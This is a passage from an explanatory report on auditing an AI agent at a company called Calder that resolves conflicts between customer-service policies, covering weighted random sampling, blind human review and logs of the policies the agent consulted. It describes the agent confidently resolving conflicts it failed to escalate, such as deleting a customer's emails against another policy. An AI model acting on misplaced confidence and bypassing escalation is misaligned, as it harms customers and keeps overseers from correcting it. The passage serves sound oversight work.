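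Complaints can't replace this audit. A customer who gets her emails deleted has no reason to object, and she wouldn't know that another policy said to keep them. A second model can't replace it either, because models find different problems. When Dang and colleagues ran their system with three models, only 5% to 17% of the gaps were found by all three. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 without the system's guidance fully recovered only 14 of 36 problems the system had found.

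A random sample has to be fairly large because missed conflicts are rare. If reviewers check 100 of the 865 unescalated cases, there is a 29% chance that they will find none of the ten missed conflicts. From that result, they could rule out only totals above about 24, at the usual 95% level of certainty.

Calder can use reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where conflicts seem likely, such as just inside the threshold. But it must also sample the agent's most confident cases, because those include the conflicts that the agent resolved out of habit. Suppose reviewers check 50 of the 165 cases nearest the threshold and find two conflicts, then check 50 of the other 700 and find one. Each reviewed case represents 3.3 cases in the first group and 14 in the second, so the estimate is about 21 missed conflicts. Without this weighting, applying the rate of three conflicts per 100 reviewed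 cases to all 865 would give about 26.

The reviewers should see escalated and unescalated cases mixed together, without being told which is which, so the agent's decision doesn't influence theirs. They also need a record of the policies the agent opened, so they can tell a failed search from misplaced confidence. Once the agent is in use, Calder should keep sampling the same way, because kinds of request that were not in the trial will arrive.
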